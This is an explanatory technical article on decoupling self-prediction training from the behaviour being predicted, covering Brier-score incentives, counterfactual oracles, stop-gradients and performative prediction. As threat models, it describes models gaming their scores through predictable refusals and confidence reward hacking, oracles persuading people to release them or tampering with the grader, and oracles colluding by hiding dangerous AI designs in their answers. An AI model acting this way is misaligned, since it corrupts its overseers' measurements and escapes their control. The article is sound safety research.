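# Decoupling self-prediction training from the behavior being predicted

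## How a model can raise its self-prediction score by changing its behavior

Self-prediction training teaches a language model to forecast its own behavior. Trainers describe a situation to the model and have it state what it would do there, or how often. They compare that self-prediction with the model's object-level behavior, which is what it does when it faces the situation, and adjust the model to improve the match. Because the same weights produce both the forecast and the behavior, the adjustment can change either. The score may rise because the model forecasts better, or because it now behaves in ways that are easier to forecast. Decoupling means arranging the training so that only better forecasts raise the score.

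Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used tasks of this sort in *Looking Inward*. They embedded a prompt, such as a number sequence to continue, in a hypothetical question, and asked whether the model's continuation would be even or odd. Then they ran the bare prompt in a separate context to check the answer. They asked about a property of the output because a model could answer "what would you output?" by ignoring the hypothetical question and continuing the sequence.

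### Why developers want accurate self-predictions

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company hopes its Claude models will behave, lists trying "to accurately predict your own behaviors when asked to do so" among the behaviors it calls broadly safe. Developers learn how a model behaves by testing it, but tests cover only a small share of the settings it will meet in use. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) notes that this gap is especially acute for long tasks involving tools and several parties, which are expensive to construct and hard to measure faithfully. If a model could reliably say what it would do, its predictions could substitute for missing tests. Binder and colleagues hope for models that report their beliefs and goals honestly, but they also warn that the same ability might help a model get around human oversight or coordinate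 with copies of itself without communicating.

Stated confidence is a special case of self-prediction in which the model predicts how likely its own answer is to be right. It matters in fields like medicine and law, but standard training tends to make it less accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to rewards that depend only on whether the answer is correct. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a known answer, and a confident error gets the same reward as an admission of ignorance.

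None of this requires introspection in the stronger sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That dependence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also internally represent the fact that it is in that state, so that the report is not just a direct effect of the state on the model's words. A self-prediction score measures only accuracy, and general knowledge can supply much of that. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, the models' forecasts of their own rates correlated with the measured rates at 0.24, while their answers about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with those rates at 0.28. A model that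 always does the same thing can forecast itself perfectly without any access to its internal states.

### Policies, gradients and scoring rules

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text it receives. This rule for assigning probabilities is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the score would change if that weight increased slightly. The training algorithm moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the score, computes a new gradient, and repeats.

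Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on examples that pair a prompt with the desired answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a formula assigns each one a reward, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded outputs more probable, so the training data doesn't need to include desired answers. Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights (often a LoRA) that they can switch on or off.

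Grading a probability forecast takes some care. Suppose a model takes some action A 70% of the time, and the grade is simply the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. An honest forecast of 70% earns 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.70, so the formula pays for exaggeration. A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The standard example is the Brier score, here with a minus sign so that higher is better:

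$$S(q,a) = -(q-a)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated probability and $a$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Such rules favor calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success: of the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 70% confidence, about 70% are right.

Honest reporting is guaranteed to be optimal only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that condition and study forecasts that people read and act on, such as a newspaper's prediction of a bank run that sends depositors to the bank. They call a prediction a fixed point if it is still accurate after it has had its effect. In their bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, and accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one over another. They show that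 the forecast with the best expected score is in general not a fixed point. They also warn of a separate danger, that a forecaster might have reason to bring about the more certain fixed points. Self-prediction training can create a similar pull toward certainty even if nobody reads the forecast, because the model's weights already connect the forecast to the outcome.

### The coupled objective and its gradient

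Write $q_\theta$ for the model's forecast about a given situation and $a$ for what it does there. The average self-prediction score is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[S(q_\theta, a)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the model's possible actions, weighted by how probable each one is. The weights $\theta$ appear in two places, in the forecast and in the policy that generates the outcome. Writing the average as a sum, $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,S(q_\theta,a)$, and applying the product rule gives

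$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial q}\,\nabla_\theta q_\theta\right] + \mathbb{E}\big[S(q_\theta,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the general form of this identity for any parameter that appears in both a probability distribution and the quantity being averaged. The left-hand piece, the prediction term, moves the forecast toward what the model does. The right-hand piece, the behavior term, changes what the model does by making each action more or less probable according to how well the forecast scored when the model took it.

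Whether the behavior term enters a training run depends on how the trainers compute the gradient. If they sample an action, treat it as a given label and differentiate only the score, the gradient contains only the prediction term. If they use reinforcement learning that rewards the forecast and the action together with the self-prediction score, the gradient contains both terms. The behavior term requires only sampled actions and their scores, so it is present even when the score is not a smooth function of the action, as with text.

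Ordinary gradient training can also change both the prediction and its target when the target is a smooth function of the weights. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict their own internal activations and noted that the optimizer had no built-in bias toward adjusting either the prediction or its target. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarizes the hypothesis that simpler internal states are easier to predict, so a network that learns to predict itself also learns to simplify itself.

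### A worked example with the Brier score

Let the model take action A with probability $p$ and predict that it does so with probability $q$. The expected Brier score is

$$-\left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right]$$

The squared gap is the penalty for a wrong forecast. Better forecasting cannot reduce the other term, $p(1-p)$, which penalizes behavior that is hard to forecast. At $p = q = 0.7$, the forecast is exactly right but the score is still −0.21. A model that always takes A and forecasts A with probability 1 scores 0.

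Now hold the forecast at 0.7 and ask what happens to the behavior. When the model takes A it scores −0.09, and when it does anything else it scores −0.49. The difference, 0.4, is the slope of the expected score in $p$ (in general, $2q-1$). The slope in $q$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero here because the forecast is already correct. So the prediction term has nothing left to do, and the behavior term pushes the model toward taking A more often. A few points along the way:

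| Probability of A ($p$) | Forecast ($q$) | Expected score | Slope in $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.21 | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.17 | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.16 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 | +0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

In the second row, the model has become less accurate about itself, yet its score has gone up. The forecast then catches up with the behavior, which steepens the slope, and the cycle repeats until the model always takes A. If the model had started at 30%, the slope would have been −0.4 and training would have eliminated A. The slope is zero only at exactly 50%, and any small departure from there grows.

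Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule (one under which the true belief is the only best report) would not remove the incentive to become more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues use a standard characterization of these rules, in which an accurate forecast's expected score is a strictly convex function of the true probability. Such a function is highest at 0 or 1, so an accurate forecaster scores best when the outcome is certain. Probabilities of 0 and 1 need not score equally, and the strength of the incentive depends on the rule.

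The behavior term rewards predictability whether or not the behavior is good, though more predictable behavior is sometimes desirable. A model that helps with 30% of a certain kind of request, and ought to help with more, gets a better score by refusing all of them. Similarly, a model scored on its stated confidence can do well by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting confidence near zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Developers also can't tell from a high score alone whether a model has self-knowledge or just behaves the same way every time.

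Other rewards in the same training run can counteract this effect if they are large enough. Suppose the alternative to A is the better action and its task reward is 0.3 higher. At a forecast of 0.7, the net slope is still +0.1 toward A. The difference in task reward would have to exceed 0.4 to reverse the slope at that forecast, and would have to be larger still at higher forecasts.

### Incentive and side effect

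The behavior term creates an incentive to change the behavior in ways that raise the score. Deleting the term removes that incentive, but the behavior can still change because the same weights produce both the forecast and the behavior, and a training step that improves the forecast updates those weights.

The size of this side effect is easy to write down for the example. If the trainers follow only the prediction term, with a small step size $\eta$, the probability of A changes by approximately

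$$\Delta p \approx \eta \cdot 2(p-q)\cdot\left(\nabla_\theta p \cdot \nabla_\theta q\right)$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two gradients. It is zero if no weight influences both the forecast and the behavior. There is little reason to expect it to be exactly zero in a network that uses the same weights for both. Its sign depends on the particular network, so a model that learns to predict A more often may choose A either more or less often. Training on forecasts about one situation can also change behavior in another.

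At $p = q$, the average side effect is zero because there is no forecasting error left to correct, but the incentive still has its slope of 0.4. An observed rise in predictability does not show which of the two caused it. If learning to say "A" happens to make the model take A, its behavior becomes more predictable even without the incentive. Telling them apart requires comparing runs with and without the behavior term.

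Blandfort and Pawar measured this side effect in language models fine-tuned on records of their own behavior. The resulting change in object-level behavior is called behavioral drift.

### Four ways to separate prediction from behavior

Trainers can save a frozen copy of the model, record what it does, and score predictions against that record. The outcomes then no longer depend on the weights being trained, so the behavior term is exactly zero. This removes the incentive to change behavior to raise the score, but training can still change behavior as a side effect. The record can also become outdated. If the frozen copy took A 70% of the time and the trained model has drifted to 75%, a forecast of 70% matches the record perfectly but is wrong about what the trained model does when trainers measure it again. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about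 training on fixed explanation labels, where the model may learn to explain its earlier checkpoint.

A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but lets no training signal flow back through it. Applying one to the behavior removes the model's incentive to change that behavior for a better score, while the answer key still keeps up with the current model. The side effect again remains. The stop-gradient has to block every route by which the training signal from the score could reach the behavior. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a trainer who uses reinforcement learning methods to estimate the gradient of the whole expected score optimizes the outcome again.

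Another option is to use separate weights for the self-prediction. A prediction head is a small added output module that reads the model's internal activations and produces the self-prediction. An adapter can do the same job if the trainers switch it off whenever the model acts. As long as they update only the added weights, the policy does not change, which deals with both the incentive and the side effect. Premakumar and colleagues also added prediction outputs to their networks, but they trained all the weights jointly, so training could still change the activations.

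Counterfactual scoring is based on the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a question-answering system that is rewarded only in the occasional episodes where its answer is erased before anyone reads it. For self-prediction, the rule would be to score a forecast only when nothing that produces the behavior could have seen it. This addresses only the part of the incentive that arises when a model reads its own forecast and can then act to make it come true. In the objective $J(\theta)$ above, the forecast is not an input to the behavior, so counterfactual scoring leaves both the behavior term and the side effect in place. To remove the behavior term as well, a trainer would have to combine counterfactual scoring with a frozen snapshot, a stop-gradient or separate weights.

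## The counterfactual oracle: scoring only predictions that nobody reads

AI safety researchers call question-answering systems oracles. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devised the counterfactual oracle for these systems in general. The design is meant to remove an oracle's incentive to give self-fulfilling answers.

### One episode, step by step

1. Users ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
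2. The oracle makes its prediction.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the prediction. The probability of erasure, ε, is small.
4. If erasure happens, no person ever sees the prediction. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
5. If erasure doesn't happen, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the users read the answer.

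Armstrong and O'Rourke have the oracle shut down before anyone reads its answer because they assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. The oracle gets no reward for giving that answer, because the answer works only if someone reads it, and the reward is already fixed at zero before anyone does.

The design depends on an independence condition. Write $h$ for everything that happened before the prediction, $e$ for the erasure, $q$ for the prediction and $o$ for the outcome. For every outcome and any two predictions $q$ and $q'$,

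$$P(o\mid h,e,q)=P(o\mid h,e,q')$$

In words, once erasure has happened, it makes no difference to the outcome what the oracle predicted. The expected reward for predicting $q$ is then

$$\varepsilon\sum_o P(o\mid h,e)\,S(q,o)$$

and $q$ appears only inside the score. If people read the scored predictions, the probabilities would depend on $q$ as well, and the oracle could raise its reward by changing the outcome. Under the condition it can't, so a proper scoring rule makes an honest forecast of the unread world the best answer.

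Suppose a bank has a 40% chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast. If depositors read a forecast of 40%, that chance doesn't change, but if they read a forecast of 90%, they start a run that raises it to 90%. When the oracle is trained on the Brier score (negated, so higher is better) of forecasts that people read, a forecast of 90% scores −0.09 on average and a forecast of 40% scores −0.24, so the oracle does better by predicting 90%. When it is scored only on forecasts that are erased before anyone reads them, the bank's chance of failing stays at 40% whatever the oracle predicts. A forecast of 40% still scores −0.24 on average, but a forecast of 90% now scores −0.49.

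The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw. Brier scores are never above zero, so an oracle that could make erasure less likely would gain by doing so.

### Versions for squared error and for sequence predictors

Armstrong later simplified the design. The prediction is a number $x$, and the outcome $Y$ depends on the number that people see. Erasure replaces that number with 0, so the expected loss on the scored episodes is

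$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y(0)-x)^2\big]=\big(x-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(Y(0)\big)$$

The variance measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the choice of $x$ does not affect it. In Armstrong's simulation, $Y(0)$ had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and erasure happened on one turn in ten. The oracle averaged the outcomes of the erased turns, and the average quickly settled near 1.

Armstrong ran the same averaging rule on predictions that people did read. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, it ended at 4, a self-confirming value at which the outcome had a variance of 16. In the rest, it got stuck at the bottom of the permitted range. Another oracle tried 101 possible answers and kept the one with the lowest loss. That answer had zero loss, and Armstrong had planted it to represent hacking the setup.

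A plain sequence predictor, which learns to continue a record of observations, has no reward to set to zero. Trainers can instead add a marker to the record, before the outcome, whenever erasure happens. The predictor's task is always to predict the next observation as if the marker were there, even when people will read the answer. Comparing this with its prediction without the marker gives an estimate of how much reading would change the outcome.

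Some variants use no real erasures. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) performs erasures only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Users lose no answers, but the accuracy of the forecast depends on how well that model represents a world that nobody observes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a predictor for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output has no influence, and warns that the assumption must be consistent with the training data. Otherwise, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. Real erasures avoid this problem because the assumption is sometimes true.

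### Erasure as the choice of a training example

Most of this setup is easier to recognize in ordinary machine learning terms. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes erasure as just the selection of an episode for training. In a selected episode, the trainers obtain the correct answer without letting the oracle's output affect it, measure how far the output is from that answer, and update the oracle. In all other episodes, they read the output but don't train the oracle on it.

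Besides saving on labeling, random selection makes the scored cases a fair sample of the ones people rely on, provided the system can't predict the draw. The decision to train on a case comes after the system has responded to it, so such a system can't treat scored cases differently from the rest. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described the same procedure for systems that imitate people. Training also continues throughout use, so the oracle can adjust when the questions change, although Wei Dai notes that it might perform very badly while it is adjusting.

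On this reading, the zero rewards are unnecessary. In the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant worried that a long run of zeros could confuse the learner, and another asked why the trainers shouldn't skip the update instead. In reinforcement learning that follows the gradient of the expected reward, both approaches have the same effect on average, because giving every read prediction a reward of zero favors no answer over another. The zeros can still add noise, so skipping the update is better.

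### Few scored answers, about a world with no readers

With ε = 0.01, 10,000 questions yield about 100 scored predictions, usually between 80 and 120. Raising ε gives the trainers more data but the users fewer answers. The table's last column gives the typical error when using only the scored cases to estimate the rate of something that happens about half the time.

| ε | Predictions scored, and never read | Predictions read | Typical error (percentage points) |
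|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 9,990 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9,900 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.7 |

The scored questions also take time to resolve. A prediction about next year's profits can't be scored until those profits are known. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe the procedure as expensive and slow, and point out that it misses chances to learn from the other cases. A participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* suggested training the predictor on existing data first and using the erasures only to correct for later changes, which seems the obvious remedy. Some erasures also require extra work. If users ask whether a medical treatment works and the answer is erased, somebody still has to test the treatment so that the prediction can be scored.

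The other drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the prediction, a company earned its baseline profit. When people read it, the company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network should predict 6, but if people read that prediction, the profit would be 7.8. The prediction that would stay correct after people read it is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only on unread predictions. If every company comes up equally often, a perfectly trained network still has a mean squared error of about 19 on the predictions people read.

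Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues against asking the counterfactual question at all, because whoever reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result when readers narrow it down however they like and act on what remains. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which leaves it no choice among self-fulfilling answers. Training such an oracle would be harder, though, because sets of probabilities are difficult to elicit with a proper scoring rule. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has predictors compete in a zero-sum game to forecast what would follow from each possible decision. It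 shows that honest forecasts are optimal in theory and tests the training in a toy environment.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the question. Someone who asks about coming dangers wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the warning, which is what a counterfactual oracle predicts. Armstrong ran a contest in 2019 for good questions to ask an oracle, and conceded in the announcement, *Contest*, that the answers describe a world the oracle's users don't live in. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries for this design sped up difficult human work by having the oracle predict what people would produce. One entry asked it to predict the top posts that a research forum would publish if nobody saw the prediction. That prediction is useful even though people do read it, since the aim is to get the posts early.

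### Several oracles at once

Erasing one oracle's prediction does not stop people from reading another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices on the assumption that nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other oracle's.

Suppose two oracles forecast the fictional company with a baseline of 6, and people respond to either forecast in the same way. If the second oracle predicts 6, the company earns 7.8 in the episodes that score the first, so the first learns to predict 7.8. People then read 7.8 in the episodes that score the second, so the second learns to predict 8.88. Their predictions keep rising toward 10.5, the self-confirming value that the design was supposed to avoid. This happens even though the independence condition holds for each oracle throughout and neither gains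 anything by steering. If there were several self-confirming values, the design would not determine which one the oracles reached.

The remedy is to erase all the forecasts together. If two oracles each use their own draw with ε = 0.01, both forecasts are erased on about one question in 10,000. A shared draw raises that to about one in 100, but rival companies would have to agree to use one.

Armstrong concedes in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break Oracles* that two sufficiently capable oracles could cooperate without communicating. Each would hide in its answer a design for a dangerous AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward if people built it. An oracle loses little by this, because its hidden message takes effect only in episodes where its own reward is zero anyway. It gains in episodes where its own answer is erased and people read the other's. Whether oracles would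 do this depends on how they make decisions and on the security around them. A commenter suggested having each oracle predict a world in which every running or simulated copy of its own algorithm outputs nothing. The other oracle would then have no partner to trade with. Nobody in that discussion could say precisely how to find every process that counts as the same algorithm.

These scenarios require oracles that plan around each other's reasoning. Simple feedback between two forecasts is the more likely problem for current systems, because it only requires people to read the forecasts.

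### Leaks and the security of the grader

The erased prediction can also reach the world indirectly. Users who have lost an answer will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again, because if a second oracle answers the question, the first one's scored episodes come from a world where people have read an answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that a ban would work in practice. People rephrase their questions or split them into parts, and an oracle's answers to related questions have a lot in common, so reading one reveals something about the erased one.

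One contest entry made such consultation part of the method. After an erasure, a person would work out the correct answer with the oracle's help on subquestions, and the oracle's original answer would be scored against the person's. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might slant its answers on the subquestions to make the main question easier to predict. Christiano replied that each answer is scored only on its own question. The entry is safe if the trained oracle also works this way internally, but we can't confirm that from its scores.

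Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected to the assumption that the grader is secure, because a physical machine computes the score and a capable enough system might find a way to influence it. Wei Dai answered that the risk seems much smaller if the machine only stores the prediction and computes a simple distance to an independently produced answer. Christiano added that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't optimize for tampering, so any tampering would have to come from goals the model had acquired in some other way. Wei Dai accepted this but was uncomfortable that training would have to produce a rather unnatural kind of agent, one that minimizes its error while treating the correct answer as something it can't affect, even if it could.

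### Predictors that find self-fulfilling answers anyway

Even if a capable predictor never encountered a self-fulfilling prophecy in training, it could infer from general knowledge that some answers come true when people believe them, and start giving those answers. Rubi and Johannes point out that data from before the oracle existed can't rule this out. The oracle's predictions had no influence on that data, so a model that accounts for its own influence scores exactly as well on it as a model that doesn't.

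Random erasure does better. A predictor that reports the self-confirming 10.5 for the company with a baseline of 6 gets a squared error of 20.25 whenever its answer is erased, and the random draw comes too late for it to switch answers. Training therefore discourages this policy on any kind of question that comes up often enough for some of the answers to be erased. The effect is weak for rare questions, and it disappears if the predictor can tell in advance which answers people will read.

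The case for the counterfactual oracle also barely addresses predictors that optimize for more than the current question. Such a predictor might give a slightly worse answer now to get easier questions later. Wei Dai argued that gradient descent should remove this tendency because sacrificing accuracy lowers the current score. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was less confident. When one episode can affect the next, a system may naturally pursue its goals across episodes. A training method that keeps whichever copies do best over many episodes would select for this directly.

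Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent such goals from forming by training on a fixed dataset, with no feedback from predictions that people use. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects never influence its training. When several answers would be self-fulfilling, separate code chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. They also forbid using accuracy after deployment to choose between saved versions of the predictor, since that would favor versions that make the world easier to predict.

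### Hiding a self-prediction from the run that tests it

In self-prediction, the outcome is the model's own behavior, which can change if the model reads its forecast. A model that has just written "I would refuse" may go on to refuse because it can see those words. Counterfactual scoring therefore requires a run in which the model can't see the forecast. Trainers can start a separate context that contains the situation but not the forecast, as Binder and colleagues did. The independence condition then holds for everything the model reads.

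Self-prediction training can score every forecast, whereas Armstrong's design scores only those that nobody reads. A company has only one next quarter, so a forecast of it that people have read can't also be tested as if they hadn't. A language model can face the same prompt many times, so trainers can test every forecast in a hidden run and still read it themselves. With 10,000 questions, they get 10,000 scored predictions instead of 100. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses labels of this kind. It edits a prompt, checks whether the model's answer changes, and uses the results to train models to predict the effect of such edits on their own behavior. Training improved the models' accuracy on a kind of edit they had not trained on, the removal of a hint from the prompt.

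The scored run has to be actually isolated from the forecast. The forecast can still reach the model through notes saved from earlier sessions, or through other copies of the model that have seen it. Even with full isolation, the model learns to predict only how it behaves when it hasn't seen the forecast. Suppose a model refuses a request 70% of the time in a fresh context but 80% of the time after stating what it expects to do. Training will teach it to say 70%, which is wrong whenever the forecast stays in context. Running the situation with and without the forecast in context would measure the difference.

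### The route through the weights

Hidden runs leave the behavior term in place, because the independence condition compares two predictions while holding the weights fixed, and training changes the weights. The probability of an action in a hidden run, $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$, doesn't depend on the forecast, but it does depend on $\theta$. In Armstrong's setting the corresponding probability is $P(o\mid h,e)$, which contains no $\theta$, because companies don't run on the oracle's weights. Removing the incentive in self-prediction takes a stronger condition, that the outcome used for scoring does not change when training changes the weights:

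$$\nabla_\theta P(a\mid h)=0$$

The earlier Brier example, with the probability of A and the forecast both at 0.7, shows the difference. Suppose the trainers test the model in 100 fresh contexts and it takes A in 70 of them. If they use reinforcement learning and reward each action with the forecast's score minus the average score of −0.21, the runs with A get +0.12 and the others get −0.28. The update makes A more likely, even though the forecast didn't appear in any of the 100 runs.

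Labels from hidden runs therefore still need either a frozen snapshot, which meets the stronger condition, or a gradient block, which keeps the prediction score from influencing the behavior. Wei Dai's version of the oracle already includes such a block, because supervised learning doesn't reward whatever produced the label. The block also has to cover choices made outside the gradient. If trainers save ten versions of a model and keep the one that best predicts its own current behavior, they are selecting partly for predictable behavior. Bengio and colleagues warn of the same effect in deployed predictors.

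Hiding the forecast adds nothing when the labels come from a snapshot's record made before the forecast existed, because that record can't contain it. Hiding can help when trainers use only a gradient block. If the model acts in the same context in which it made the forecast, it can still read the forecast and behave accordingly, and training then tends toward fixed points.

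## What mathematics shows about stop-gradients and frozen snapshots

A model's forecast of its own behavior can influence that behavior either because the model reads the forecast or through the weights that forecasting and acting share. One function can describe both routes. Let $p$ be the probability the model assigns to taking some action, and let $f(p)$ be the probability that it takes the action once it has predicted $p$. If $f$ is constant, the forecast has no influence.

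For the weights, $f$ is a simplification. Many settings of the weights produce the same forecast, and they needn't all produce the same behavior.

### Optimal predictions and stable predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They separate two senses in which such a prediction can be the best one. Write $S(p,q)$ for the average score of forecast $p$ when the event has probability $q$. A prediction is performatively optimal if it gets the best score once its own effect counts:

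$$p_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\max_p\, S\big(p, f(p)\big)$$

It is performatively stable if it gets the best score against the behavior it led to, with that behavior held fixed:

$$p_{\text{st}} \in \arg\max_p\, S\big(p, f(p_{\text{st}})\big)$$

In the second formula, the search varies only the forecast. A stop-gradient on the behavior has the same effect during training, and so does a frozen record.

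Perdomo and colleagues define both terms for all of a model's weights $\theta$, using a map from the weights to the data the deployed model encounters. The self-prediction objective $J(\theta)$ fits this definition, and maximizing it in full gives a performatively optimal model.

### Stable predictions are exactly the fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a prediction is performatively stable if and only if it is a fixed point, $p = f(p)$.

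Suppose first that $p = f(p)$. The true probability is $f(p)$, which equals $p$. Under a proper rule, no report scores better than the true probability, so $p$ is stable.

Now suppose $p$ is stable. Then $p$ is a best report when the true probability is $f(p)$. Under a strictly proper rule, the only best report is the true probability, so $p = f(p)$.

If training with a stop-gradient converges and the model can express the right forecast, the forecast it learns will match the behavior that results from it. The theorem does not establish whether training converges or which fixed point it reaches.

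Treutlein and Hudson also describe the difference as a game. One player chooses the forecast to get the best score, and the other sets the behavior to $f(p)$. If they move at the same time, the game is in equilibrium (neither player can gain by changing only its own move) only when the forecast is a fixed point. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the response, it picks the performatively optimal forecast instead.

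### A model that leans toward its own forecast

Suppose a model that predicts refusing a certain request with probability $p$ then refuses with probability

$$f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$$

The only fixed point is 0.6. The expected Brier loss (the Brier score without its minus sign, so lower is better) is

$$(p-f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p)) = 0.3 - 0.1p$$

The trainers start with a model that predicts a refusal rate of 0.9. They save a snapshot, record that it refuses 75% of the time, and train the model to predict 0.75. That training changes how often the model refuses, so they save a new snapshot, record its refusal rate, and train again.

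| Prediction | Behavior it leads to | Gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.0375 | 0.2325 |
| 0.6375 | 0.6188 | 0.0188 | 0.2363 |
| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 (joint optimum) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Each round halves the gap, but the loss rises from 0.21 toward 0.24 because the model's behavior is getting closer to a coin flip, which makes it harder to predict. Someone who watched only the loss would conclude that training was failing.

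As a side effect, the behavior also moves from 75% refusals to 60%. No part of the training rewards this change, and here it makes the score worse. Trainers who never refresh the snapshot stop at the second row, where the prediction is 0.75 and the re-elicited behavior is 0.675.

An optimizer that counts the forecast's effect on behavior minimizes $0.3 - 0.1p$. This loss falls as $p$ rises, so the best forecast is 1. The model then refuses 80% of the time, and the loss is 0.20. Compared with the fixed point, the forecast's error of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the loss, but the more predictable behavior reduces it by 0.08.

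### Why joint optimization misreports

The slope of the Brier score along $f$ shows where the error comes from:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S\big(p,f(p)\big) = 2\big(f(p)-p\big) + f'(p)\,(2p-1)$$

The first part pulls the forecast toward the behavior. The second is the pull toward certainty from the earlier Brier example, multiplied by how strongly the behavior responds to the forecast. At a fixed point the first part is zero, but the second is zero only if the fixed point is exactly 50% or $f$ is flat there. At the example's fixed point of 0.6, the second part equals 0.1, so the optimizer keeps changing the forecast.

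Oesterheld and colleagues generalize this result. They show that if $f$ is smooth and drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out distribution, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. The usual guarantee for proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

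The exaggeration is smaller when the influence is weaker. In a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in here so that $f(p) = 0.475 + 0.25p$, the honest forecast is about 63.3%. The joint optimizer reports 70%, and the event then has a probability of 65%. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated influences, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average straight-line (Euclidean) distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the distribution it led to.

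A nearly accurate forecast can still change behavior a lot. Oesterheld and colleagues construct cases in which the slope of $f$ is just below 1, the only fixed point is close to one end of the scale, and the best-scoring forecast is close to the other end. That forecast is nearly right because the behavior has followed it almost all the way, so checking the model's accuracy would reveal very little of the change.

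An alternative to blocking the gradient is to change the scoring rule, which can work in principle when there are two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small if $f$ has a known maximum slope. However, the incentive for accuracy then varies enormously, so accuracy near 67% might matter vastly more than accuracy near 50%. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small. This limit may be avoidable, since trainers can often reduce a language model's behavior to yes-or-no questions. The uneven incentives seem a serious problem on their own, and even the exponential rule favors some fixed points over others.

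### When retraining settles down

Retraining on successive snapshots repeats the step $p_{t+1} = f(p_t)$. Close to a fixed point $p^*$,

$$p_{t+1}-p^* \approx f'(p^*)\,(p_t-p^*)$$

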